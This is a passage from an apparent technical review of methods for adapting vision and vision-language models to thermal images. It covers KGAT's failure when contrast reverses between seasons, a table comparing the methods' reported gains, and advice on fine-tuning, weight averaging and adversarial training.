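If nearly all the training images come from cold nights, people may be brighter than the background in almost every one, and this relation will look very stable. KGAT then gives slightly more weight to all images that contain people, whether they are brighter or darker than the background, but very few show them darker. The detector could therefore come to depend more on people being brighter, which fails in summer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme temperatures and large hot objects can weaken the method.

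The theory behind KGAT also assumes that more radiation always produces a higher grey level. A camera that adjusts the contrast of each part of the image separately can break this rule, because two equally warm objects may appear at different grey levels.

Training on winter images and testing on summer ones would show whether KGAT helps or harms when contrast reverses. The blur and noise tests cannot show this because they barely change the order of the classes.

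### Which method suits which data?

The gains below use different measures and start from different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Thermal training data | Clean gain | Gain on corrupted images | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyThermal | Pairs | Better depth estimates than visible-trained encoders | None reported | None reported |
| TMT | About 70,000 pairs | 6.4 points of accuracy over CLIP | Not tested | Not tested |
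| T-CLIP | Pairs and generated captions | Recall@1 from 0.3% to about 8% | None reported | None reported |
| Thermal-Det | Simulated images and about 250,000 pairs | 0.7 to 4.4 AP points over Grounding DINO | Not tested | Not tested |
| SALC and KGAT, YOLOv8 | Labelled boxes | Loss of 5.1 to 7.7 AP50 points from ordinary training | 2.2 to 5.6 AP50 points | 45 to 58 AP50 points |

TMT has the best evidence for classification with unlabelled pairs. Captions are more useful if people will search a thermal archive with written descriptions. A developer who has only labelled photographs can start with simulated images, and one who also has unpaired thermal images can try domain adaptation.

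Ordinary fine-tuning is the method to try first when there are enough labelled thermal images, since it beat Thermal-Det on six of seven datasets. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, as WiSE-OD does, needs no further training and may help with corrupted images. Adversarial training makes sense if someone could tamper with the image files and some loss of accuracy on clean images is acceptable.

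The first four methods in the table fine-tune without adversarial examples, so they could make a model either easier or harder to attack. Attacking CLIP and TMT with the same PGD settings on the same thermal crops would be an easy way to find out, because it needs no new training data.
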